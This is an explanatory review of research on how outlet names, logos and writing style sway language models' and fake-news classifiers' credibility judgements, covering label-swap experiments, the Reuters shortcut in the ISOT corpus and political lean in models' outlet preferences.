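# How Source Names and News Logos Affect AI Judgements of Whether Content Is True

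## What a source name can and cannot tell a model

People now ask language models, and vision-language models that also read images, whether a news story, post or screenshot is credible. The answer depends on the content, but it can also depend on which outlet's name appears on it, such as Reuters, the BBC or the Daily Mail. Researchers have found that changing an outlet's name or logo can change a model's answer even when the text of the story stays the same. In other experiments, the name made little difference or even made models less likely to accept the story as true.

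Suppose a model reads two copies of a short report that a fire in a ferry's engine room has closed a port for the night and that two of the crew are in hospital. The copies are identical except that one carries the line "Reuters" and the other names no source. What can the model learn from the name?

A source name can be evidence of work that the text doesn't show, such as a phone call to the harbour master or an editor's request for a second confirmation before publishing. An agency's name can serve this purpose because the agency has published many thousands of stories that other people have had the chance to check. If 98 of every 100 past reports turned out right (an invented figure), someone who knows nothing else about the ferry has good reason to start out about 98% confident in the agency's report. This record matters most when the story offers little to check, and much less when it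 reproduces the coastguard's log.

All of this assumes that the ferry report came from the outlet, because the outlet's record bears only on its own reports.

### Attribution and provenance

Attribution is the stated origin of content, and provenance is its actual origin. A source cue is anything in the input that indicates where content comes from, such as an outlet's name or logo, a web domain, a byline or a "via Reuters" line. A model that receives only text or pixels receives the attribution but cannot verify the provenance from that input alone. Anyone can type an outlet's name or paste its logo, and the more often forgers do so, the weaker the name or logo becomes as evidence. Software around the model can check provenance, for instance by fetching the page from the outlet's own site.

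A masthead, the title banner of a newspaper or site, does not guarantee that the outlet published the article beneath it. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) wrote their own news articles, rendered them as screenshots and added the mastheads of eight real outlets. None of those outlets had published the articles, but the models' answers still changed with the masthead. Liao and Cao call the masthead "a rendered identity, not a verifiable provenance signal".

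The opposite mismatch occurs when the organisation stays the same but its name is written differently. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, measured how often twelve language models preferred one outlet over others. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its ordinary name, but only 53% of the time under @apfactcheck, its handle on the social network X. The organisation's record was the same in both cases, so the change in preference came from how the name was written. Khan and colleagues point out that an impostor with a well-chosen name could exploit this.

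Newspapers routinely print reports without naming their source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicates and matched 18.9% of them to an article at a different outlet. Of 150 matched pairs they classified, the largest group (52) was news-agency copy. Papers that buy such copy may cut the agency's credit before printing it, so the ferry report with no named source may well be the Reuters report. If it is, the two copies deserve the same belief, and a model that scores the named one higher is responding to a credit that a sub-editor cut from the other.

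### From an input to a number

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. The answer is "yes" if the token for Yes scores higher than the token for No. A vision-language model first converts the image into a series of numerical vectors, then processes these with the tokens of the question to compute the same kind of score.

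Researchers often record a model's scores for Yes and No instead of its written answer, because two Yes answers can have very different scores. Liao and Cao subtract the score for No from the score for Yes, which gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of Yes over No. Zero means even odds, and positive values here favour "credible". With the Daily Mail's name on the page, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged +1.48. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 1.48 gives odds of about 4.4 to 1, and dividing 4.4 by 5.4 gives a probability of Yes of about 81%.

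Each extra point of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale, but its effect on the answer depends on the starting point. A move from +0.5 to −0.5 reverses the answer, while a move from +5 to +6 leaves it at Yes, with a probability above 99% throughout. Two outlets can therefore differ widely in log-odds and still get the same answer from a model.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) show a model two tables that disagree about a fictional person or thing, for example on someone's nationality, and ask which value is right, A or B. They record the probability of A first with no sources named, then with a source attached to each table. They subtract the first probability from the second because a model may favour A for reasons unrelated to the sources. A positive difference means that A's source influenced the model more than B's. They also present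 every pair in both orders, since many models favour whichever option comes first or second.

### Three questions that sound alike

Experimenters put different questions to models, and reports of their results tend to run them together under the word "credibility".

- Rate the source. Liao and Cao ask: "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared outlet ratings from three language models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1) with those of professional rating services.
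- Choose between stories. Khan and colleagues show a model two news stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names and ask which has the higher journalistic standards. Schuster and colleagues also force a choice, though between two conflicting facts.
- Judge a claim true. Metales and colleagues ask for True or False. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, ask whether retrieved evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. An answer of this kind is a veracity judgement.

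When a model is asked whether a source is trustworthy, the outlet's name is the proper evidence and the accompanying article is close to a distraction. A model that answers that question differently for the New York Times and the National Enquirer is, at least partly, doing what it was asked to do. The name bears only indirectly on whether a claim is true, through the outlet's record, and only if the attribution is genuine.

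A finding about how a model rates sources cannot settle how it judges claims, partly because reliable outlets sometimes publish errors and unreliable ones publish some accurate information, such as football scores. A model could consistently rate Reuters as reliable and judge a particular Reuters story to be wrong.

The sources a model says it prefers do not always match the ones it chooses. Khan and colleagues ranked outlets by asking each model outright and then by observing which stories it chose. How closely the two rankings agreed varied widely across models and sets of sources. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour for 195 combinations of model and source contrast, such as a newspaper against a private individual. In 139, asking outright produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the model's behaviour. In 38, roughly one in five, a significant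 preference reversed. Stated ratings are therefore a fair guide to the direction of a preference, though sometimes wrong, and a poor guide to its size.

Metales and colleagues found that famous outlet names did not make models more likely to accept false claims. They gave models false claims about invented people, with three reports supporting each claim, and compared reports attributed to invented outlets with reports attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 34% of the claims under either set of names when the three reports differed in wording. When the reports were identical, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 90% under the invented names and 55% under the famous ones.

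The phi4 result is the more interesting one because Khan and colleagues had found that phi4 was among the models with stronger source preferences. The same model can apparently favour some outlets when it chooses a story without being more likely to accept a claim attributed to a famous one. The comparison is loose, since the two teams' prompts differed in much besides the question, and identical text from three rival newsrooms may itself look suspicious. Even so, it is enough to show that a model's veracity judgements cannot be inferred from a trust score.

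### Label swaps and shortcuts

Reuters and the National Enquirer cover different events in different prose, so a model that scores them differently may be reacting to the subject, the style, the sourcing or the name. To separate these, an experimenter can do a label swap, changing only the source cue or the reliability label on the same content and comparing the model's answers. A reliability label is a rating, such as HIGH or LOW trust, that a system attaches to a source separately from its name.

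In a test by Su and colleagues, each piece of evidence consists of a text, the web domain it came from and a reliability label, HIGH or LOW. They swap the labels and leave the texts and domains unchanged. The model always outputs its top-scoring token rather than sampling at random, so any difference between its answers before and after the swap comes from the labels. Other experimenters use no ratings and swap the outlets' names instead.

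Swapping the source name or logo on a story can show that it changed a model's answer, but judging whether the change was a mistake requires some knowledge of whether the story was true. If a two-line report contains nothing the model can check, relying on the name of a good outlet may be the best option, provided the name is genuine.

The more worrying case is a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in some data without determining it, and that a model uses instead of doing the real task. The 311 training claims that Su and colleagues used make a shortcut possible, because the correct answer was "refuted" for every claim with a LOW-trust source. A model could get all of those right by reading the trust label and ignoring the evidence, but it would then fail on a true claim paired with a low-rated site. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the question.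 An outlet's name is most of what a model needs to judge whether the source is trustworthy, but it is only correlated with whether a given claim is true.

Psychologists used this method long before language models existed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under names the students trusted or distrusted. Some booklets named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the source of an article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, and others named *Pravda*. Opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones, although both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had gone. Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether the trusted names had raised belief or the distrusted ones had lowered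 it, because nobody in their study read the articles without a source name. The unsigned copy of the ferry report provides that baseline.

### Outlet ratings as a yardstick

To test whether a model ranks outlets sensibly, researchers need a ranking to compare it with. Several of the experiments use Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website founded by Dave Van Zandt in 2015 that rates outlets for political bias and factual reporting. Liao and Cao check their model's ordering of outlets against it. Su and colleagues take their HIGH and LOW labels partly from it, and fill the gaps with a hand-made list of about 150 domains and some rules about web addresses. Loru and colleagues use it alongside NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100.

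According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. Failed fact checks make up 40% of the factual-reporting score, the quality of sourcing 25%, openness about ownership, funding and authorship another 25%, and one-sidedness the remaining 10%. Reuters gets the full ten points on a separate credibility score, which consists of up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for lack of political bias, up to two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years.

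The credibility score therefore reflects more than how often an outlet makes errors. Under the published formula, a small new outlet with a "High" factual rating and a clear lean to the left or right earns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 points, which is medium credibility. A large, long-established outlet with a factual rating one step lower but no marked lean can earn 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8, which is high credibility. A model's agreement with these scores may therefore reflect outlets' size and political moderation as well as their accuracy.

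Critics in journalism have called Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings subjective and unscientific, though the ratings agree fairly closely with NewsGuard's. Media Bias/Fact Check describes them as human assessments, does not claim that they are scientifically conclusive, and says that its political scale suits the United States best. It rates more right-leaning than left-leaning outlets as low in credibility. Its *About This Data* attributes this to the outlets that people submit for review, the growth of partisan disinformation networks, and anti-science editorial positions. That explanation will not settle the matter for a reader who suspects the raters of political bias.

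Such disputes affect how the experiments are interpreted. Qwen2.5-VL-7B put the odds at more than four to one that the Daily Mail is a credible source, but Media Bias/Fact Check gives the newspaper a low rating. Liao and Cao count this as an error by the model, though they also describe the ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Someone who thinks the rating is too harsh would attribute the error to Media Bias/Fact Check instead.

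## Classifiers trained on a corpus where "Reuters" marks the true articles

Before people could ask a language model whether a story was true, researchers trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new texts into categories. Many used the ISOT corpus, also known as "Fake and Real News", which contains 21,417 articles labelled real and 23,481 labelled fake. Reuters published all the real articles, while the fake ones come from various websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Studies that use the corpus routinely report accuracy above 98%, which is odd because judging whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the story.

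In ISOT, the articles labelled real are exactly those that Reuters published. A classifier that appears to judge veracity could therefore label every article correctly by identifying which ones came from Reuters, which is a much easier task.

The agency's name alone is nearly enough to separate the real articles from the fake ones. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found the name in 99.21% of the real articles, which usually open with a city and "(Reuters)", and in 0.04% of the fake ones. At those rates, a rule that labels an article real whenever it contains the word "Reuters" would make about 180 mistakes in 44,898 articles, an accuracy of 99.6%, but it would also accept any forgery that included the word.

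### Taking the name away

Verma, an independent researcher, audited the corpus by removing such giveaways and measuring how well classifiers still did. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that carry the "fake" label) and recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. In one test on 7,766 articles, Verma's best simple classifier correctly flagged 3,536 fake articles, missed 44 and wrongly flagged 24 real ones, giving a precision of 0.993, a recall of 0.988 and an F1 of 0.9905.

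Every ISOT article has a subject tag. Real articles have the tag "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six others, such as "left-news". A classifier that saw only the tag scored an F1 of 1.000. If a study feeds the tag to its classifier, the resulting score therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier judges the text.

Verma classified the text itself using logistic regression, which gives each word or two-word phrase a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Verma retrained the model after each removal.

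| Change to the corpus | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9935 |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicate articles removed | 0.9865 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

Removing the name "Reuters" lowered the classifier's F1 score by 0.0049. Removing duplicates lowered it by 0.0070, because 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. With both removed, the score was still 0.9814.

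The word "Reuters" sorts the corpus nearly perfectly, but classifiers do almost as well without it because they can use house style, the habits of wording and layout that an outlet's editors impose on everything it publishes. Reuters reporters attribute statements with "said" and name the day of the week. The flagged sites wrote "featured image", credited Getty Images and invited readers to watch a video. These habits don't make a story true or false, but together they identify the publisher about as well as its name does.

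Verma tested how widely this information was spread by deleting the words with the largest weights and retraining. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. Headlines alone gave about the same score, as did training on 543 articles instead of 27,177. Banning a short list of words would not fix this, and a screening system that hides outlets' names from its model would still pass on much of the same information.

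Some earlier researchers thought deleting the name was enough. Wu and Ye (2023), in *FakeSwarm*, noticed that articles opening with "Reuters" were always real, removed the source information, and called the result "as objective and unbiased as possible". Their system then scored above 97%. The subject tags also separate real articles from fake ones completely, though Wu and Ye wrote that the tags were no help in doing so.

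Retraining after a deletion shows that the remaining text can replace the name, but not how much a classifier relies on the name when it is present. The classifier's weights can show this. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) examined the weights of a logistic regression trained on a different corpus, with 260 outlets. Of 30,000 words and phrases, "tass" (the Russian state agency) ranked third in importance, "ap" seventh and "natural news" ninth. They also ran SHAP, a popular tool for explaining a model's predictions, on the same classifier. SHAP's list of important words left out nearly all the outlet names that were in the top 50 by weight, and included words like "in" and "the". An auditor who relied on SHAP here could easily have concluded that outlet names hardly mattered.

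### New topics and new collections

A classifier that has learned to recognise a publisher's style should do worse when the style changes. Verma trained classifiers on ISOT's political and general news, then tested them on Reuters world news and on fake articles with other tags. The best simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Three in ten of the articles it flagged as fake were genuine Reuters reports.

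Most of that fall came from a change in the proportion of fake articles. Only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before, so there were many more real articles to flag by mistake. When Verma restored the old proportions, F1 recovered to 0.9427. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 5.2 points. Verma attributes this drop entirely to a loss of skill, but average precision also tends to drop when fakes become rarer. The rebalanced F1 is more reliable, and it still shows a loss of nearly five points.

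Splitting the corpus by date, with older articles for training and newer ones for testing, barely lowered the classifiers' performance. Reuters' house style hardly changed over the period, so even a realistic-sounding test on later articles would not have exposed the shortcut.

Verma then tested the classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The results are given as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gets 0.5. Three classifiers that had scored above 0.99 within ISOT scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, and all three were less accurate than always answering "real".

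This comparison is a little unfair, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, used full articles instead. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on ISOT and tested it on two other collections. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the real and fake classes, was 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on a collection from a Kaggle competition and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. A change of subject may explain some of the failure on FakeNewsNet, which is mostly entertainment news, but the Kaggle collection is mostly political, like ISOT. The model's 54.8% accuracy and 0.354 macro-F1 on the Kaggle collection are what it would get by giving every article the same answer.

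These classifiers may learn something broader than the style of one agency. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, tested a classifier whose true training articles had all come from Reuters. It was 72.7% accurate on 100 true Reuters stories and 67.3% accurate on 100 from the New York Times, a difference small enough to be chance. After the reviewers edited half the stories in each set to make them untrue, accuracy dropped to about 50%. The classifier apparently accepted much professional news writing whether or not it was true.

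Kishi and colleagues also asked current language models to label the articles without first training them on these collections. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.851 on ISOT, compared with 0.667 on the Kaggle articles and 0.604 on FakeNewsNet. Kishi and colleagues don't report removing "Reuters" from the articles, so Llama may have relied on the name or the style, or the articles may have been in its original training data. ISOT is an easy test for a prompted model too, and a high score on it is weak evidence that the model can judge truth.

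### Why a more capable model lost more

Verma tested whether a better model would rely less on house style, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that takes account of word order and context, which the simple classifiers mostly ignore. Within ISOT, DistilBERT was nearly perfect, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the new topics, it lost 12.9 points of average precision, compared with 5.2 for the best simple classifier. With the proportions of real and fake articles restored, its F1 was 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the simple classifier. At its ordinary cut-off, DistilBERT flagged almost every article as fake.

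Verma's explanation is that the ISOT corpus has no false Reuters reports and no true reports from the flagged sites. A classifier that checked the facts would therefore get the same training scores as one that recognised the publisher, so training would not favour checking facts. Recognising the publisher is far easier, so the classifier learns to do that. A more capable model learns to do it more precisely, which helps only while the publisher's style matches the label. Adding more articles of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding false reports from reliable outlets and true reports from unreliable ones would.

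I would expect most of this argument to hold for other models, but the experiment behind it is small.

 

Verma used one model with standard settings, although all five repeat runs gave results in the same direction. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits that the simple classifiers did not. Verma argues that the extra input could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of house style, so it may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

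Older results on other corpora agree only partly with Verma's. When Bašić and colleagues tested on outlets that were absent from the training data, DistilBERT lost 15.9 points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 9.3. DistilBERT had started higher, so the two finished almost level, at 75.4% and 74.5%. The larger model lost more accuracy in both studies, but it ended up clearly worse only in Verma's.

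### When the label belongs to the publisher

ISOT is an extreme case because one outlet supplied every real article. Corpora with hundreds of outlets can have a similar problem if their compilers label outlets rather than individual articles. Fact-checking a million articles is impractical, so compilers often look up each outlet's rating, for instance on Media Bias/Fact Check, and apply it to everything the outlet published.

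Some of the resulting labels are wrong for the individual article. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and closely resembled the BBC's coverage, but it was labelled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail was.

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on a corpus of this kind. When they divided the articles at random, so that the same outlets appeared in training and testing, it was 96.9% accurate. When they used a source-disjoint split, with each outlet's articles entirely in training or entirely in testing, average accuracy fell to 80.4%. Accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on the choice of outlets. RoBERTa did better on test outlets that resembled training outlets with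 the same label.

The researchers also shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything. A model could then predict an article's label only by recognising its outlet and remembering the label that outlet had been given. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%. Recognising outlets is therefore enough to score almost as high as with the real labels, though this doesn't prove that RoBERTa did the same with those.

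Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, tried to make the shortcut harder to use. They gathered 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves. Their classifier scored 0.48 on familiar publishers and 0.37 on unfamiliar ones, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score did not drop on Covid-19 stories, though it had seen none in training. Excluding outlets of one political leaning from training had a much larger effect. Scores on the excluded outlets fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when they were right-leaning and from 0.49 to 0.30 when they were left-leaning.

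Training on a wide range of publishers seems to help. When Kishi and colleagues added a large publisher-labelled corpus to ISOT's training articles, macro-F1 on the Kaggle collection rose from 0.354 to 0.704, while the score on ISOT fell only from 0.999 to 0.993. The added labels were crude, but they came from many outlets, so a classifier could no longer rely only on whether an article sounded like Reuters.

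Many of the posts in social media datasets come from news organisations, so a model's overall score can overstate how well it classifies posts by ordinary users. For *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, Belanger (2026) built a dataset that separates the two, and found that language models generally classified the news content more accurately, by a margin that varied with the subject and the training method. This doesn't show that the models recognised particular outlets, since news content may be easier to judge for other reasons.

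### Adding a source cue to someone else's article

The most direct test of a classifier trained on ISOT would be to add "(Reuters)" to false articles and count how many it then labels real. Verma, Kishi and colleagues, and Wu and Ye did not run this test. The closest experiment concerns classifying an article's political bias as left, right or neither.

Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, studied six models trained on articles labelled with their outlets' political ratings. The models predicted those ratings with 78% to 87% accuracy. Chun and colleagues then replaced each model's final layer and trained only the new layer to name the outlet. It named the correct outlet 54% to 78% of the time, so the models' internal representations of the articles contained a good deal of information about who had published them.

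To find out whether the models used that information, Chun and colleagues put a single sentence typical of one outlet at the start of an article from an outlet with a different rating. Some of these sentences named the outlet, such as "View all New York Times letters." Others did not, such as Politico's "You can unsubscribe at any time." Neither sentence bears on the article's politics. The more effective insertions changed BERT's answer 62% of the time on average and RoBERTa's 57%. Those averages exclude the weaker half of the whole-sentence and template insertions and 95% of those based on smaller quirks of style, so a typical insertion would have changed the answer less often.

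Chun and colleagues also built a model that learns to ignore sentences that identify the outlet. Insertions changed its answers much less often, in most cases under 20% of the time, but its accuracy was about 68%, compared with roughly 80% for the ordinary models. It may have lost some accuracy because the ignored sentences contained real political content. But the test labels were outlet ratings, so the ordinary models may have scored higher partly by recognising the outlet.

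## Swapping outlet names between real news stories

Chun and colleagues changed classifiers' answers by putting one outlet's stock phrases into another outlet's article. Those classifiers had learned a label for each outlet during training. General-purpose language models are not trained on such labels, but their training data includes a lot of text about news outlets, and several teams have tested whether this affects which stories the models choose. The teams asked the models which outlet was more credible, which story was better journalism or which article to cite, but not whether a story was true.

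### Ratings from the web address alone

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The models had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 for unfamiliar sites. All nine rated reuters.com above 0.9.

Each company's larger models declined to rate sites more often than its smaller ones did, especially when the sites had few visitors. The smaller models more often mistook which organisation they were rating. Five of the nine models thought aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, belonged to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose site is aldf.org. Models can therefore rate a site on another organisation's reputation because the two addresses are similar.

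Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with a list that combines six sets of ratings by human experts, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the human experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from overlapping training data. If so, a second model's rating of an outlet adds less information than it seems to, because both ratings may be based on the same descriptions.

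The ratings also had a political lean. Left-leaning sites in the sample had higher expert ratings, so Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from the model's for 2,683 sites with a measurable partisan audience in the United States. After this adjustment, seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites. (Their abstract attributes this bias to all nine, but in their results it is not significant for GPT-4 and o1-mini.) Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the models to identify as Republicans made all nine favour right-leaning sites instead.

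### Choosing between stories with the same meaning

A model that rates Reuters highly when asked about it might still ignore the name when reading an article. Khan and colleagues tested twelve models both directly and indirectly. In the direct test, a model ranks two outlets by their journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it acts as a news editor, reads two stories on the same topic labelled with different outlets' names, and picks the one it would prefer to publish.

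The main set has 60 outlets that American readers would mostly know, 20 each from the left, the centre and the right. ChatGPT wrote 25 pairs of stories, each pair from a one-line topic such as rain cutting short a Macklemore concert in Chicago. Khan and colleagues call the stories in a pair semantically identical. Two stories written separately from the same line can differ in detail, but these differences should largely average out when each outlet is compared with 59 others over 25 pairs.

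An outlet's preference percentage is the number of comparisons it won divided by the number it took part in. Suppose there are three outlets, A, B and C, and each pair is compared ten times. If A beats B eight times and C nine times, A has won 17 of its 20 comparisons (85%). If B beats C six times, B has won 8 of 20 (40%) and C has won 5 of 20 (25%). The average across outlets is always 50%, since every comparison has one winner and every outlet takes part in the same number.

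A model with no preference would give every outlet about 50%, so the standard deviation of the percentages measures how strong its preferences are. With 60 outlets, the highest possible value is just over 29 points, which a model reaches if it always follows one strict ranking of the outlets.

| Model | Ranking outlets directly | Choosing between stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 28.97 | 18.08 |
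| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.19 | 20.96 |
| Phi-4 | 29.16 | 19.56 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 26.79 | 18.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.73 | 21.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.65 | 7.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.35 | 19.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.73 | 10.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 28.78 | 10.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.46 | 16.85 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (8B) | 21.27 | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen (7B) | 19.64 | 16.29 |

Most models ranked the outlets almost as strictly as possible when asked directly, but much less strictly when they had stories to read. Some of this gap is inevitable, since a model that sees only two names has no other information to use. But the gap varies widely between models. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B have similar figures in the first column, but Qwen's figure in the second is twice Mistral-Nemo's.

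Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. In the table, this is clearly true of the Llama and Qwen pairs and marginally true of the Phi pair. But Mistral-Nemo has weaker preferences than the smaller Ministral-8B, and GPT-4.1-Mini has slightly weaker preferences than the smaller GPT-4.1-Nano.

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, also matters. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Llama started as the same model, but Meta trained the first to follow instructions and DeepSeek trained the second on worked reasoning from its R1 model. They scored 19.01 and 4.14 respectively when choosing between stories. A low score does not prove that a model judged the stories on their merits, because a model that always picked whichever story came first would score 0.

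Khan and colleagues compare two models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of outlet pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four outlets make six pairs, so if two models disagree only about which outlet comes third and which fourth, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Models with strong preferences had strongly correlated rankings, which fits the agreement that Yang and Menczer found between models' ratings.

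### The AllSides experiment

Real outlets' reports of the same event differ in more than wording, unlike ChatGPT's stories. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used articles from AllSides.com, an American site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of the same event side by side. They describe the data as 3,855 events with three articles each, but their appendix gives 3,855 as the number of articles, which would make 1,285 events.

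The model again plays an editor and picks the article it would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. Khan and colleagues shuffled the articles so that every order of left, centre and right came up equally often, and ran each model under six conditions:

- *Source Hidden*: the model sees only the titles and texts.
- *Source Shown*: it also sees which outlet published each article.
- *Do Not Be Biased*: it sees the outlets, and the prompt tells it to ignore preconceived notions about them and focus on the quality of the article.
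- Three label swaps: the texts stay the same but the outlets' names change places. In the left–right swap, for example, a CNN article might carry the name of Fox News and the Fox News article the name of CNN.

Showing outlet names substantially shifted most of the larger models' choices towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. Right-leaning articles were already at a disadvantage, and the names added to it. When the names were swapped, the choices followed the names, and models readily selected right-leaning articles that carried a left-leaning or centrist name. Smaller models chose more evenly among left, centre and right. Instructing models not to be biased had little effect, and in some cases increased the preference for the left and centre.

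Comparing *Source Hidden* with *Source Shown* reveals that names matter, but swapping the names gives a cleaner measure of how much. The left's lead is the share of left-leaning articles chosen minus the share of right-leaning ones. If this lead is the sum of an effect from the texts, C, and an effect from the names, N, then it is C + N with the true names. After a left–right swap it is C − N, because the swap reverses the names' effect and leaves the texts' effect unchanged. C is therefore half the sum of the two leads, and N is half the difference. For example, if the lead were 12 points with the true names and −8 after the swap (invented figures), the texts would account for 2 points and the names for 10.

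*Source Hidden* tests whether the two effects add together. If they do, hiding the names should give a lead of C, halfway between the other two results.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* and found roughly this pattern. They took 1,340 events from AllSides in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning passage, and had five models answer a question about each event with citations. Their index is left-leaning citations minus right-leaning ones, as a percentage of the total. It ranged from 4.97 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5-14B. All five models favoured the left-leaning passages, but only modestly, since even the highest score means that about 55% of citations went to them. Removing the outlets' names left only a slight lean to the left. Swapping the names moved the index about as far again in the same direction,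 which nearly reversed the original bias.

Dai and colleagues also asked the models which way each article leaned politically. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time from the text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. The passages averaged only about 89 words, which may be too little for anyone to detect a political slant. Longer articles might influence a model's choice more. The text may also reveal its publisher, as it did to the classifiers trained on Reuters copy. In that case, part of the effect that this arithmetic attributes to content comes from the outlet's reputation, because the model recognizes the outlet's house style.

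### A bias towards outlets or towards politics

A model that keeps recommending left-leaning news could be responding to liberal arguments or to the names of outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, regardless of the articles' content. The swaps favour the second explanation. Dai and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by publishing right-leaning content under a left-leaning outlet's name.

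Khan and colleagues go further and argue that conclusions about models' implicit political bias change substantially once source preferences are taken into account. One study they have in mind is a survey by the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were significantly biased. The swap results don't explain that finding, because the models in the survey wrote their own answers to political questions and had no outlets to choose between.

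A preference for left-leaning outlets need not be political either. The left-leaning group in Khan and colleagues' set includes the Associated Press, and the right-leaning group includes Breitbart and the Epoch Times. A model that judged outlets only on reliability, in line with the usual ratings, would also tend to favour the left. But Yang and Menczer's subtraction suggests that reliability explains only part of the preference, since most of their models favoured left-leaning sites by more than the expert ratings would justify. If the experts themselves lean left, the true bias is larger.

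### Names, handles and web addresses

Khan and colleagues repeated their tests using outlets' web addresses and social media handles instead of names. Many models ranked the outlets in much the same order each time, so they evidently associated nytimes.com with the New York Times.

A model sometimes failed to connect a label with its outlet when the label did not resemble the outlet's name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown its name, but only 53% when shown its X handle and 51% when shown the address of its X page. The last two figures are close to the 50% average, so the model seems to have treated the handle as a middling outlet. The organisation's own web address did not cause the same drop. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen the handle too rarely in training, or that the way it splits the handle into tokens may obscure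 the name.

The models were less consistent when credentials, such as an outlet's age or its number of followers, replaced the names. Many treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between stories.

### Where the preferences might come from

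The models' rankings of outlets did not match how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". Khan and colleagues counted these documents in ten large collections of training text to test whether models associate an outlet with good journalism because the words often appear together. Fox News had a high count but a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

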